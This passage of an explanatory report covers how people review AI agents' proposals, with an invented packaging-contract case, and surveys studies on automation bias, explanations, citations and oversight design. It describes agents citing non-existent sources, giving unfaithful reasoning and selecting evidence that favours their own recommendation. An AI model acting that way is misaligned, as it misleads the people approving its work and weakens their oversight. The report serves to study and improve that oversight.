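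A company can retrain or discipline a human employee who makes a mistake, but it can't meaningfully discipline ALEX-3. Managers may feel that the system is responsible, but only people and the company can face the consequences, a gap the researchers call an "accountability wedge." Air Canada, for instance, could not shift liability for its chatbot's statements to the chatbot.

The economists Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Whoever has the information often holds the real authority. The approver of the packaging contract has the formal authority, but an approver who relies only on evidence the agent selected has given the agent much of the real authority.

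*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports a shift of responsibility in the opposite direction. Merely pairing a person with an AI system led people to assign more responsibility to the human, even when this was unwarranted. The paper warns that employees in lending, hiring and compliance may take a disproportionate share of the blame when a decision goes wrong. The two findings do not necessarily conflict. During a review, an approver could feel less responsible and check less carefully because the work seems to be ALEX-3's, and colleagues could still blame that approver after a loss.

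### What a request for further review reveals

After the review, Wiles and colleagues asked managers whether they wanted someone else to check the documents too. The control group consisted of managers with the AI-tool label whose companies don't list agents. In that group, 98% said yes when requesting the extra check was free, and 45% said yes when the request carried a possible cost.

Managers who made a request gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who made no request kept the tickets they had. To win tickets, a manager should have made a request whenever they thought they had probably missed more than half the errors.

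Many of the managers who declined to seek another opinion would probably have benefited from one, because the control group found only 42% of the errors on average. The managers' choices matched their performance just 58% of the time, not much better than chance. A manager's decision not to seek another opinion is therefore weak evidence that the first review was good.

Managers at companies that list agents may have made the extra requests to avoid the work, or because they knew they had done it badly. In HCAMag, Wiles says that these managers are "kicking it down the road" because they already feel that the work is not their job. But they had also caught fewer errors, so more of them had good reason to ask. With the AI-employee label, the share whose choice matched their performance rose from roughly half to roughly two-thirds. Part of that rise is automatic, because more requests will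 match performance better in a group that misses most of the errors.

If the packaging company added a "request another review" button with no penalty for using it, approvers would probably send almost every proposal to a second person, so a request would reveal almost nothing about the proposal. Penalizing unnecessary requests would reduce the number of requests, but it could also discourage approvers who are right to be unsure. The company could instead require a reason with each request, such as "I couldn't confirm the supplier's delivery record". The experiment did not test this, but a reason would at least direct the second reviewer to a specific problem. This leaves open whether second reviews catch more defects.

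### Does disclosing AI use change scrutiny?

All the managers in the AI-tool and AI-employee groups knew that AI was involved, but an approver at work may not know. In *GPT in the Loop*, Yang, Allen and colleagues studied the difference this knowledge makes at a large consulting firm in June 2023. They hired two master's students with consulting experience to act as junior analysts and write four research briefs of the kind managers use when bidding for client projects. The analysts wrote each brief without AI and then revised it with ChatGPT 3.5.

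Managers in only one of two classrooms learned which briefs had involved ChatGPT. Each manager judged both versions of two briefs. Of the 45 who came, 27 finished: 16 who knew the source and 11 who didn't.

The managers who didn't know the source could not tell the versions apart. They thought the analysts had used ChatGPT for 77% of the briefs in each version. Managers who were told that a brief was written without ChatGPT still believed 41% of the time that the analysts had used it.

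Participants who knew the source were willing to put about 13 percentage points more of a brief into the client pitch. This was true of briefs written with and without AI, so managers may value openness about how a brief was made, whatever the method. But everyone who knew the source sat in the same room, and 18 people dropped out, so other differences between the two groups could also explain the result.

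Disclosure also lowered managers' estimate of the hours analysts had spent on a ChatGPT brief, relative to one written without ChatGPT, by about a quarter. The ChatGPT versions had actually taken longer, because the analysts had to write the original first. In *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, a later paper on the same experiment, Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025) conclude that managers undervalue work that analysts do with ChatGPT.

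Disclosure changed how much credit managers gave the analysts and how much of the text they would use. It is unknown whether it also changed how carefully they checked the text, because the experiment had no planted errors and did not measure checking. A greater willingness to use the text could reflect well-placed trust or over-reliance. The briefs also came from people who had used an early ChatGPT model to revise their own work, which is very different from an agent preparing a contract by itself.

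The loss of credit gives employees a reason to hide their use of AI. The managers strongly wanted analysts to disclose it (4.3 on a scale of 1 to 5) but were less willing to tell their own supervisors (about 3.6). A purchasing manager might similarly pass off an agent's proposal as their own work. If a company wants approvers to know the source, having the software label the proposal is safer than relying on the person who submits it.

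### What to put on the cover

Kropp and colleagues and Fuller (2026), writing in the *Harvard Business Review*, both want people to remain responsible, but their advice about labels appears to conflict. Kropp and colleagues argue against treating agents like employees. In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller recommends treating them more like employees, with defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluation. He argues that this makes an agent's contribution easier to understand and improves adoption. A company can give an agent a defined role and test its work every month without giving it a human name.

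So far, little evidence supports giving an AI agent a human name. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, the AI-employee label raised managers' comfort with the idea of managing an AI employee by 11 points from 58%. It did not make them more eager to adopt AI tools, but about 89% of the AI-tool group already wanted to, which left little room for an increase. With a plain description such as "drafted by AI purchasing software", approvers can see where the proposal came from, and it avoids the risk that a human name may make them less careful.

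Wiles and colleagues recommend giving each agent a human owner who is explicitly accountable, and setting minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes decisions. In HCAMag, Wiles says this owner should be held responsible if the agent does something wrong. In a purchasing department, the owner and the approver may be different people. If the company names both without dividing the work between them, each may assume the other has checked the contract.

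The cover of the packaging proposal could read as follows (the names are invented):

- **Drafted by:** AI purchasing software
- **Instructions and limits set by:** Dana Ruiz, head of purchasing systems
- **Decision to sign:** Martin Okafor, purchasing director, who answers for this contract

Ruiz is responsible for what the agent may do and for fixing its known faults. Okafor alone is responsible for the decision to accept the contract, even if he asks a colleague for another opinion. He should be named before the review starts, because expecting to have to justify the decision can only affect the review if he expects it beforehand.

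The arrangement is fair only if Okafor has the time, information and power to refuse. If he has ten minutes for 40 claims and can't see the agent's instructions, naming him mainly gives the company someone to blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* recommends writing down who can override a decision and how to escalate it, and giving employees a safe way to report near misses. None of these experiments tested whether naming one accountable person improves reviews, so the recommendation to name one rests on the older research on accountability and on common sense.

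### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in recruitment, in judging the creditworthiness of individuals and in the safety components of certain regulated products. The developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

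- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a label on each draft or makes the overseer personally liable for every mistake.

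These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices.

Article 14 would normally apply to an agent that the packaging company used to rank job applicants, even for a junior post, but not to one that buys cardboard boxes, however large the contract. The Act classifies systems by the risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so a company can't use it to decide which commercial commitments deserve the most careful approval.

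## Judging the proposal apart from the agent's recommendation and wording

The agent's proposal will probably name the recommended supplier in its first lines, so Martin Okafor, the purchasing director in the packaging case, will read the quotations with that answer already in mind. The company can weaken this influence by having him record his own judgement before he sees the agent's recommendation.

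### Recording a judgement first

Okafor can't judge an offer he hasn't read, so the software has to show him the file in stages:

1. He reads what the company needs and what limits it set for the agent. He writes down a fair price, the longest term he would accept and anything that would make him refuse.
2. The software shows him the three suppliers' quotations and terms, without the agent's ranking or reasons.
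3. He records a provisional choice, his main reason for it and how sure he is.
4. The software shows him the agent's recommendation and reasons.
5. He makes the final decision. If he has changed his mind, he notes which fact changed it.

The first stage takes a few minutes and is useful even when nobody can split the file. The last stage leaves a record the company can check. If Okafor's first choice often differs from the agent's, but his final choice always matches it and he can rarely name a fact that changed his mind, he is probably deferring to the agent.

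The separation is never complete, because the agent chose which three suppliers to include. It may also have drafted a contract with only one of them, which reveals its recommendation. It helps to show the quotations as the suppliers sent them, in alphabetical order, and to withhold the draft contract until Okafor has recorded his choice.

*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes software that enforces this order for documents such as grant applications and tenders. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's. The software then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences. For each criterion, it also shows the AI's justification, excerpts from the document and the relevant policy clause. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on one research paper but did not test whether it improved reviewers' decisions.

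### Anchoring and the weight given to advice

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number that a person has just seen. In a 1974 demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

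The price in an agent's proposal is much more informative than a rigged wheel, so Okafor should let it influence him to some extent. Psychologists measure the extent with the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Okafor's first estimate of a fair price for two years of boxes is $360,000. The agent recommends paying $400,000, and after reading its reasons he settles on $390,000. He has moved $30,000 of the $40,000 between his first estimate and the agent's figure, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean he ignored the advice, and 1 would mean he adopted it entirely.

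A high weight doesn't always mean over-reliance. If the agent had compared last month's quotations and Okafor was working from memory, 0.75 might be sensible. The measure also works only if the agent hasn't influenced the first estimate. If Okafor saw the agent's $400,000 before making his own estimate, he might start at $385,000, and the calculation would miss most of the agent's effect on him.

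People may give more weight to advice from software than to advice from other people. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked participants to estimate a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. In both cases they relied more on their own first estimate than on the advice. Committing to a judgement first makes people less likely to be swayed by bad advice, but it can also stop them from correcting a poor judgement when the advice is good.

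### Cognitive forcing and its costs

Cognitive forcing is any design that makes people think about a problem before they can use a ready answer. The idea comes from medicine, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The researchers tried three forms of forcing:

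- Participants made a decision first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise.
- Participants had to wait before the suggestion appeared.
- Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked to ask for it.

These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the AI's suggestion and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a company may see less improvement among the reviewers who most need it.

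In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. If people approving proposals behaved the same way, they would wrongly approve fewer but wrongly reject more.

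Whether that is a good exchange depends on whether the person or the agent judges better. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. Combinations tended to do well where people alone were better than the AI, and badly where the AI alone was better.

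Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026) reports an example of the second case. Researchers asked language models, 346 managers and three MBA-trained investors to predict which of 30 live Kickstarter projects would raise more money. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation to the actual ranking, the human forecasters scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74. A strong model's forecasts became less accurate when the human forecasts were added. But the human forecasters were judging strangers' projects and probably had little private knowledge to contribute. Okafor, by contrast, may know that the company plans to drop the product that needs the boxes, which a comparison of quotations would not reveal.

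*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports on workshops in which people oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most participants treated this as a grading job. They set out to mark every test by hand and then compare their marks with the AI's, which would save no time. Some then proposed concentrating on tests where they expected the AI to do badly, such as those with full marks, no marks or unusual answers.

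Purchasing has similar cases, such as a quotation far below the others. In the earlier packaging contract example, which used invented figures of a 5% chance of a defect and a $60,000 loss, an extra $50 of Okafor's time would pay for itself if it raised his catch rate by about 1.7 percentage points. For the $400 tape order, an extra $5 of his time would have to raise the rate by 25 points. Both calculations leave out any change in wrongful rejections.

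The effect on goodwill is harder to estimate. An approver who resents the extra step can type "looks fine" in the box and move on, so the step delays the decision without making the approver think about it. Advice on how to avoid this is often vague. Mitchell and colleagues compiled an inventory of oversight designs and found that some work called for "preventing automation bias" without explaining how. Other work ranged from general ideas such as "strategic friction" to specific ones such as slowing the process down. A company that tries forcing will have to work out many of the details, starting with the commitments where a mistake would cost the most.

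### Scoring each criterion before the overall verdict

When people judge a proposal as a whole, one strong impression can affect how they judge the rest of it. If the recommended supplier is 12% cheaper, Okafor may also judge its delivery record more favourably. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) proposes a remedy called the mediating assessments protocol. Decision-makers agree on a short list of criteria, assess each one separately on its own evidence, and only then reach an overall verdict.

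The method came from job interviews. In the 1950s Kahneman designed an interview for the Israeli army in which interviewers scored recruits on six traits, one at a time, before giving an overall impression. The interviewers disliked it, but the scores predicted recruits' later performance better than the earlier free-form interviews. The overall impression was also useful, provided it came last. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony rely largely on hiring research like this, so the case for using the method on contracts rests partly on analogy.

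Okafor's scores for the two-year, non-exclusive packaging contract might look like this (all invented):

| Criterion | Evidence | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Three quotations for the same term and volume | 8 |
| Delivery | The supplier's delivery logs and two customer references | 4 |
| Exit terms | Notice period and penalties in the contract | 6 |
| Supplier's finances | Filed accounts | 7 |
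| Fit with company plans | Next year's production plan | 3 |

The average is 5.6, but Okafor should not treat it as the decision. If the company will probably drop the product, the score of 3 may outweigh everything else. He can say so in the overall verdict, and the scores will show that price is not his reason for refusing. The table omits the agent's authority because it works better as a yes-or-no question. Under the original instructions, a good price could not make up for a third year.

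The company should choose the criteria before the agent starts its search. An agent that chooses them afterwards could, even unintentionally, pick criteria that favour its preferred supplier. Okafor should also score each line before reading the agent's comments on it, because five favourable comments by the same writer are not independent opinions.

People may weigh criteria differently from how they say they do. A Cornell tool called Interactive Explainable Ranking, described by Inc. Russia, looks for such differences. The user ranks the criteria by importance and then chooses between options two at a time, which people find easier than rating each one on an abstract scale. If a car buyer puts price first but keeps choosing red cars, the tool points out the pattern and suggests changing the priorities or adding colour as a criterion. It could show a similar pattern to a purchasing manager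 who puts delivery first but always chooses the cheapest quotation.

The tool won a best-paper award at the CHI conference in April 2026, but its two pilots had only four participants each. In one of them, four teaching assistants assessed ten student projects, and their results were close to the final course marks. The method needs criteria that people can put into words, so a vague but well-founded unease about a supplier would be hard to include.

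### What written reasons did at MIT Solve

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant field experiment on written reasons, run at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether each of 48 proposals should go forward to the next round. The proposals were a random sample of the 531 entries to a 2024 competition on fair access to health care.

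*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier version of the paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the set-up. GPT-4 assessed each proposal against MIT Solve's five screening criteria. Three were factual, such as whether a prototype existed. The other two required judging whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The researchers made the screening strict enough that GPT-4 would reject more than half of the proposals, and it rejected 28 of the 48.

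Each evaluator worked in two of three conditions, in random order:

- **No AI:** the evaluator saw only the application.
- **Verdict alone:** the evaluator also saw whether the AI would pass or fail the proposal on each criterion.
- **Verdict with reasons:** the evaluator saw the same verdicts, each with a short written justification.

The 228 evaluators each had two and a half minutes per proposal, set by a timer. Of these, 72 had experience at MIT Solve as staff, reviewers or affiliates. The other 156 were students and recent graduates, although press accounts describe all the evaluators as experienced.

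| Share of decisions that matched the AI's verdict | No AI | Verdict alone | Verdict with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Proposals the AI would reject | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| Proposals the AI would pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |

Most of the increase in agreement came from the verdict itself. (The 2025 version says that evaluators with AI were "19% more likely" to side with it, which probably means the 19 percentage points between 54% and 73%.) When the AI rejected a proposal on a matter of judgement, evaluators were clearly more likely to follow it if it gave reasons, by 12 percentage points. Reasons made no significant difference when it rejected a proposal on a matter of fact. The pattern was similar for experts and non-experts.

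Agreeing with the AI is only good when the AI is right, so Lane and colleagues also needed a measure of correctness. They had a separate panel of experts rate the proposals, and counted a decision as correct if it matched the panel's view. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the research, the panel had four members. Nobody yet knows which ventures will succeed, so a "correct" decision here means one that a few experts would have made.

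The newest version of the paper, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), finds that the AI's verdict alone improved decisions, while the verdict with reasons did not, even though evaluators followed it more often. The reasons "substantially" increased the number of proposals that evaluators rejected but the panel would have advanced. The 2025 version found that both forms of help led to better decisions than working without AI, and that adding reasons to the verdict gave no further improvement.

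The largest effect is on correct overrides, when an evaluator rightly goes against the AI. In the ESSEC Knowledge podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, co-author Charles Ayoubi describes proposals that the AI rejected but the experts rated highly. Evaluators who saw only the AI's verdict overrode it 80% of the time, while those who also saw its reasons did so 40% of the time.

That drop may rest on very few proposals. Across all 28 rejections, reasons lowered the override rate by only about five points, from roughly 40% to 35%. If reasons affected only the wrong rejections, a 40-point drop on those would lower the overall rate by five points only if about one rejection in eight, or three or four proposals, was wrong. This is a rough calculation from figures in different accounts of the experiment, but it is a reason not to expect the rate to halve elsewhere.

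Evidence on unusual ideas is weaker still. Lane and colleagues report that reasons "may increase" the rejection of unconventional proposals with high potential. A written case against an odd idea is easy to produce, and a hurried evaluator can adopt it. But their wording is cautious, and a small panel of experts may misjudge which odd ideas are good.

The researchers think people read the reasons instead of checking the proposal. An eye-tracking study of hospital staff rosters, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), offers some support. Participants liked the explanations that came with an AI's advice, and spent more time looking at them and less at the roster they were deciding on. But they accepted no more of the advice than before, so a shift in attention does not always change the decision.

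At MIT Solve, evaluators who clicked around more were more likely to override a rejection made on factual grounds, especially when the rejection came with reasons. Perhaps the reasons gave them something specific to check, or people who already disagreed went looking for support.

### From human proposals to an agent's own

At MIT Solve, people wrote the proposals and the AI judged them, so an evaluator could compare the AI's reasons with a proposal it had no part in writing. The packaging agent writes the proposal and also argues for accepting it. This leaves Okafor with much less independent material, so he may find it harder to override the agent.

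The advice also differs in direction. The harm at MIT Solve came from reasons to reject proposals, which led to wrongful rejections, whereas an agent proposing a contract gives reasons to approve it. The closest match is therefore the 20 proposals that the AI would pass, where agreement was 88% with or without reasons. The fall in correct overrides doesn't measure how many more bad contracts Okafor would sign.

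Agreement may have had little room to rise above 88%, and saying yes at MIT Solve only sent a proposal to another round of review, whereas approving a contract spends money. The general finding that carries over best is that reasons can lead people to follow a wrong verdict they would otherwise have rejected. This applies most directly when an agent advises Okafor against something, for example by explaining why it left out a fourth supplier.

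### When the approver knows something the agent doesn't

In the packaging case, Okafor's main advantage over the agent is what he knows from outside the file. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people still use such knowledge after reading an AI's reasoning. Their 752 online participants played hiring managers. They used ten past decisions to predict which of 40 candidates the company would hire, and earned 7.5 cents for each correct answer.

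For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told them plainly that the AI did not have this rating. For each candidate, participants recorded their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again.

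One group saw only the AI's recommendation. Another also saw a brief version of its reasoning, with one line of thought leading to the conclusion. A third saw an extensive version with three lines of thought that all reached the same conclusion.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when the person knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
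| Gain in accuracy from knowing more | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People trusted the AI less and became more accurate once they knew more than it did, whether or not they saw its reasoning. But those who saw the reasoning reduced their trust less, and their accuracy improved less. The length of the reasoning did not reliably affect whether people agreed with the AI.

The loss is small, at two to three points, and some of it may come from a difference in starting accuracy. When both sides had the same information, following the AI was the better choice, and Chen and colleagues say that seeing its reasoning improved accuracy slightly. The group that saw the reasoning therefore started higher and had less room to improve. The extra agreement in the second half does not have this problem, so it is the stronger evidence that reasoning persuaded people who had grounds to disagree.

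Participants gave in to the reasoning even after committing to their own answer, so recording a judgement first is not enough by itself. In the staged procedure, Okafor should also write down any information he thinks the agent lacks, such as a rumour that the supplier is about to be sold. After reading the agent's reasons, he can check whether any of them deals with what he wrote. If none does, they give him no grounds for dropping the concern. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Lane and colleagues tested whether such a note helps.

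The reasoning may not describe how the AI reached its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites evidence that models' reasoning traces do not faithfully represent their computations. Lane and colleagues similarly describe GPT-4's reasons at MIT Solve as plausible narratives. Okafor can still test a reason such as "This supplier delivered 97% of orders on time", because it is either true or false however the agent came to write it.

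### Length, fluency and stated confidence

People can trust an answer more because its explanation is longer, even when the answer is no more likely to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people a language model's answers to test questions and asked how likely each was to be right. People generally overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence further without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

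Chen and colleagues found no such effect of length, but their participants were choosing whether to follow a recommendation, often with good information of their own. Participants in the other experiment estimated the chance that an answer was right, and often had little besides the explanation to go on. Length may therefore matter most to readers who can't judge the content. If so, it is more likely to sway Okafor in the pages on recycled-fibre standards than in those on price.

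Ease of reading can itself make a statement more believable. In a 1999 experiment by Reber and Schwarz, people were slightly more likely to judge a statement true when its colour made it easy to read against the background. Clear writing may have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test prose style.

At MIT Solve, evaluators agreed with the AI more often when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the five criteria. Since the AI gave only one set of reasons for each proposal, the persuasive reasons may have been for proposals that were easier to judge. A better test would give different approvers the same recommendation, some in plain wording and others in polished wording. Until somebody runs that test with contracts, a company can require agents to use a fixed form with a word limit, which at least makes it harder to disguise a weak case with good prose.

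An AI system can help people judge its answers by expressing doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and, in most groups, answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers opened with first-person doubt, as in the title, people agreed with the system less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker and statistically unreliable effect.

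These phrases are useful only if the agent uses them where it is less confident. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. If an agent writes "we are confident" about every supplier, or hedges every sentence, Okafor can't tell from the wording which claims are less certain.

A percentage has the same weakness as a phrase, though it looks more exact. GPT-4 gave a probability for each criterion at MIT Solve, but Lane and colleagues warn that these figures are not true probabilities and may change if the model runs again on the same proposal. Before relying on an agent's "90% confident", a company should check how often the agent's past 90% claims were right.

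People can also give too little weight to a reliable confidence score. In an interview published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes fact-checkers who could see an AI's estimate of how likely a statement was to be true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone. They sometimes overrode it even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. An approver who has learned to distrust confident wording could also discount a reliable score.

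### When explanations do reduce over-reliance

Explanations had mixed results in older research too. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 2021 study in which explanations could make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check. Across five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. Explanations made little difference in easy mazes, where people could check the AI's answer by solving the maze themselves. In hard mazes, an explanation that marked the route made checking much quicker, and people accepted fewer wrong answers. This benefit shrank when the explanation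 was harder to follow. Offering more money for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

This happens because people weigh effort against reward, checking the AI's work only when the stakes justify the effort. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* uses an earlier reading-comprehension experiment to show why some explanations fail. Participants could check the AI's answer by reading the passage themselves or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. Both took about the same effort, and unsurprisingly, people accepted the answer without doing either.

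This helps explain why the results differ. A reader can see whether a marked route through a maze runs through a wall. At MIT Solve, the reasons that changed people's decisions concerned matters of judgement, such as whether a proposal was good enough, and reading them does not make the judgement easier to check. In the hiring experiment, the reasoning could not help with the one fact the AI lacked.

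Visible contradictions can also help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the system gave sources. An agent that edits its proposal to make every part agree may remove the inconsistencies that would have warned Okafor.

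The reader's knowledge also matters. DHInsights, a digital-health publication, reports on a study in which adding a language model's explanations to its prediction did not make physicians significantly more accurate, but did make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. A similar effect could help an approver decide which contracts to send back for another look.

Explanations can also help people use private knowledge, which at first seems to contradict the hiring experiment. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants make loan decisions using an AI's predictions of who would default. In one of his experiments, explanations that complemented what participants already knew made their decisions more accurate. Such an explanation could help a lender see which information the AI had already taken into account. Chen and colleagues' participants already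 knew exactly which fact the AI lacked, so they had less to learn from its reasoning and could mainly be persuaded by it.

Yet Chan's participants undervalued these helpful explanations. In his main experiment, some participants avoided explanations that might reveal that the AI marked down borrowers who were women or not white, but still asked for the predictions when their bonuses depended on repayment. A purchasing manager with a bonus for savings might likewise prefer not to read why a supplier's price is so low.

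For the packaging contract, a useful explanation would put the three quotations in one table, based on the same volume, contract length and delivery terms, with each price linked to the supplier's document. Okafor could then check the ranking in a minute or two. He couldn't check a paragraph on the supplier's "strong strategic fit" in the same way, and would do better to read it after scoring strategic fit himself.

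## Checking the cited sources and figures

Even when the agent's comparison links every price to a supplier's document, Okafor has to check whether the documents support those prices. The same goes for the proposal's other sourced claims, because a working link is little evidence that the source supports the claim.

### Five checks on a source

Okafor can ask five questions about the evidence for the packaging contract. The failures in this table are invented.

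| Question | Failure in the packaging contract |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The agent cites a trade association's 2025 survey of box suppliers. The association never ran one. |
| Does it contain what the agent claims? | The agent claims that the supplier delivered 97% of orders on time. In the delivery log, 97% of orders left the warehouse on time, but only 88% arrived on time. |
| Does it support the conclusion? | A certificate shows that the boxes passed a strength test, so the agent concludes that they suit the company's product. The test used a load of 10 kg, and the product weighs 18 kg. |
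| Are the sources independent? | Three articles praise the supplier's reliability, but all of them repeat the same press release from the supplier. |
| What contrary evidence is missing? | The file has references from two satisfied customers. It leaves out a third, who ended a contract because of late deliveries. |

This order saves work because the early checks are quick and can make the later ones unnecessary. For example, an assistant can search for the trade association's survey in a few minutes, and if the survey doesn't exist, nobody has to assess whether it supports the claim.

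The delivery log takes longer to check because someone has to open it and notice that it has separate columns for dispatch and arrival. The certificate is even harder to check because it is genuine and the agent reported the result correctly, so only a person who knows the product's weight will see the problem.

Okafor can test whether sources are independent by asking who originally measured or observed what they describe. Delivery records kept separately by three customers would be much better evidence than records from one, but extra copies of a press release add no evidence. If several articles share the same wording or an oddly precise figure, they probably have the same origin.

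Even a careful check of the file won't reveal a customer who left the supplier. Somebody has to look elsewhere, for example by searching court records for the supplier's name or calling a customer who isn't on its list of references.

### How often research agents' citations fail

Of the systems researchers have tested, the most similar to the packaging agent are "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) tested AI-written investment research and found that the cited sources did not confirm 10% to 20% of claims.

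One of these reports claimed that Britain's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited gave the date as 3 November. Another correctly stated that the software company Synopsys acquired Ansys for $35 billion, but the page it cited did not exist, and the researchers found no trace of it in a web archive. A bad citation is therefore a reason to look for a better source, but does not prove that the claim is false.

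*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports results from two other tests. In one, with 100 PhD-level research tasks, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The other, DRACO, drew 100 tasks from real use of the AI search service Perplexity. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. Both scores are marks against a scoring guide, so the 65% does not mean that 35% of the system's citations were wrong.

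If the packaging proposal had one citation for each of its 40 claims, failure rates of 6% to 22% would leave about two to nine claims without proper support. This is only a rough guide. The 78% and 94% come from a 2025 benchmark, and newer agents may do better. A purchasing agent would also cite mostly price quotations and internal records instead of web pages. The percentages also don't measure how often an agent leaves out contrary evidence or counts the same source three times.

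### What citations do to trust

Citations can raise trust even when they have nothing to do with the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT, were cut to three sentences, and had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to web pages that a search engine had found for that answer, while others got random pages from other people's questions.

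Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations raised trust more. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had at least one, or just under 10%. A check meant holding the mouse over the citation number to see the web address, so participants probably opened and read the cited page even less often. About 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least once during the experiment, and those shown five citations checked more often than those shown one.

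People gave lower trust ratings to the answers whose citations they checked, but they may have checked the answers they already doubted, so the ratings don't show that checking lowers trust. Ding and colleagues expected trust to be lower where people checked, because they treat trust as a willingness to leave something unmonitored. When people looked at random citations, their average trust was 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Checking may have cancelled the trust that random citations would otherwise have added, but this comparison rests on a small number of answers that participants had chosen to check.

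*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a larger experiment with a representative sample of Americans, also found that links and citations, even incorrect or invented ones, raised trust in AI search results. Like length and fluency, citations can therefore make the packaging proposal more convincing without making it more likely to be right. The participants in both experiments had no contract to sign. An approver with $400,000 at stake might open more of the links, but neither experiment tested this.

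### When people check an AI's figures

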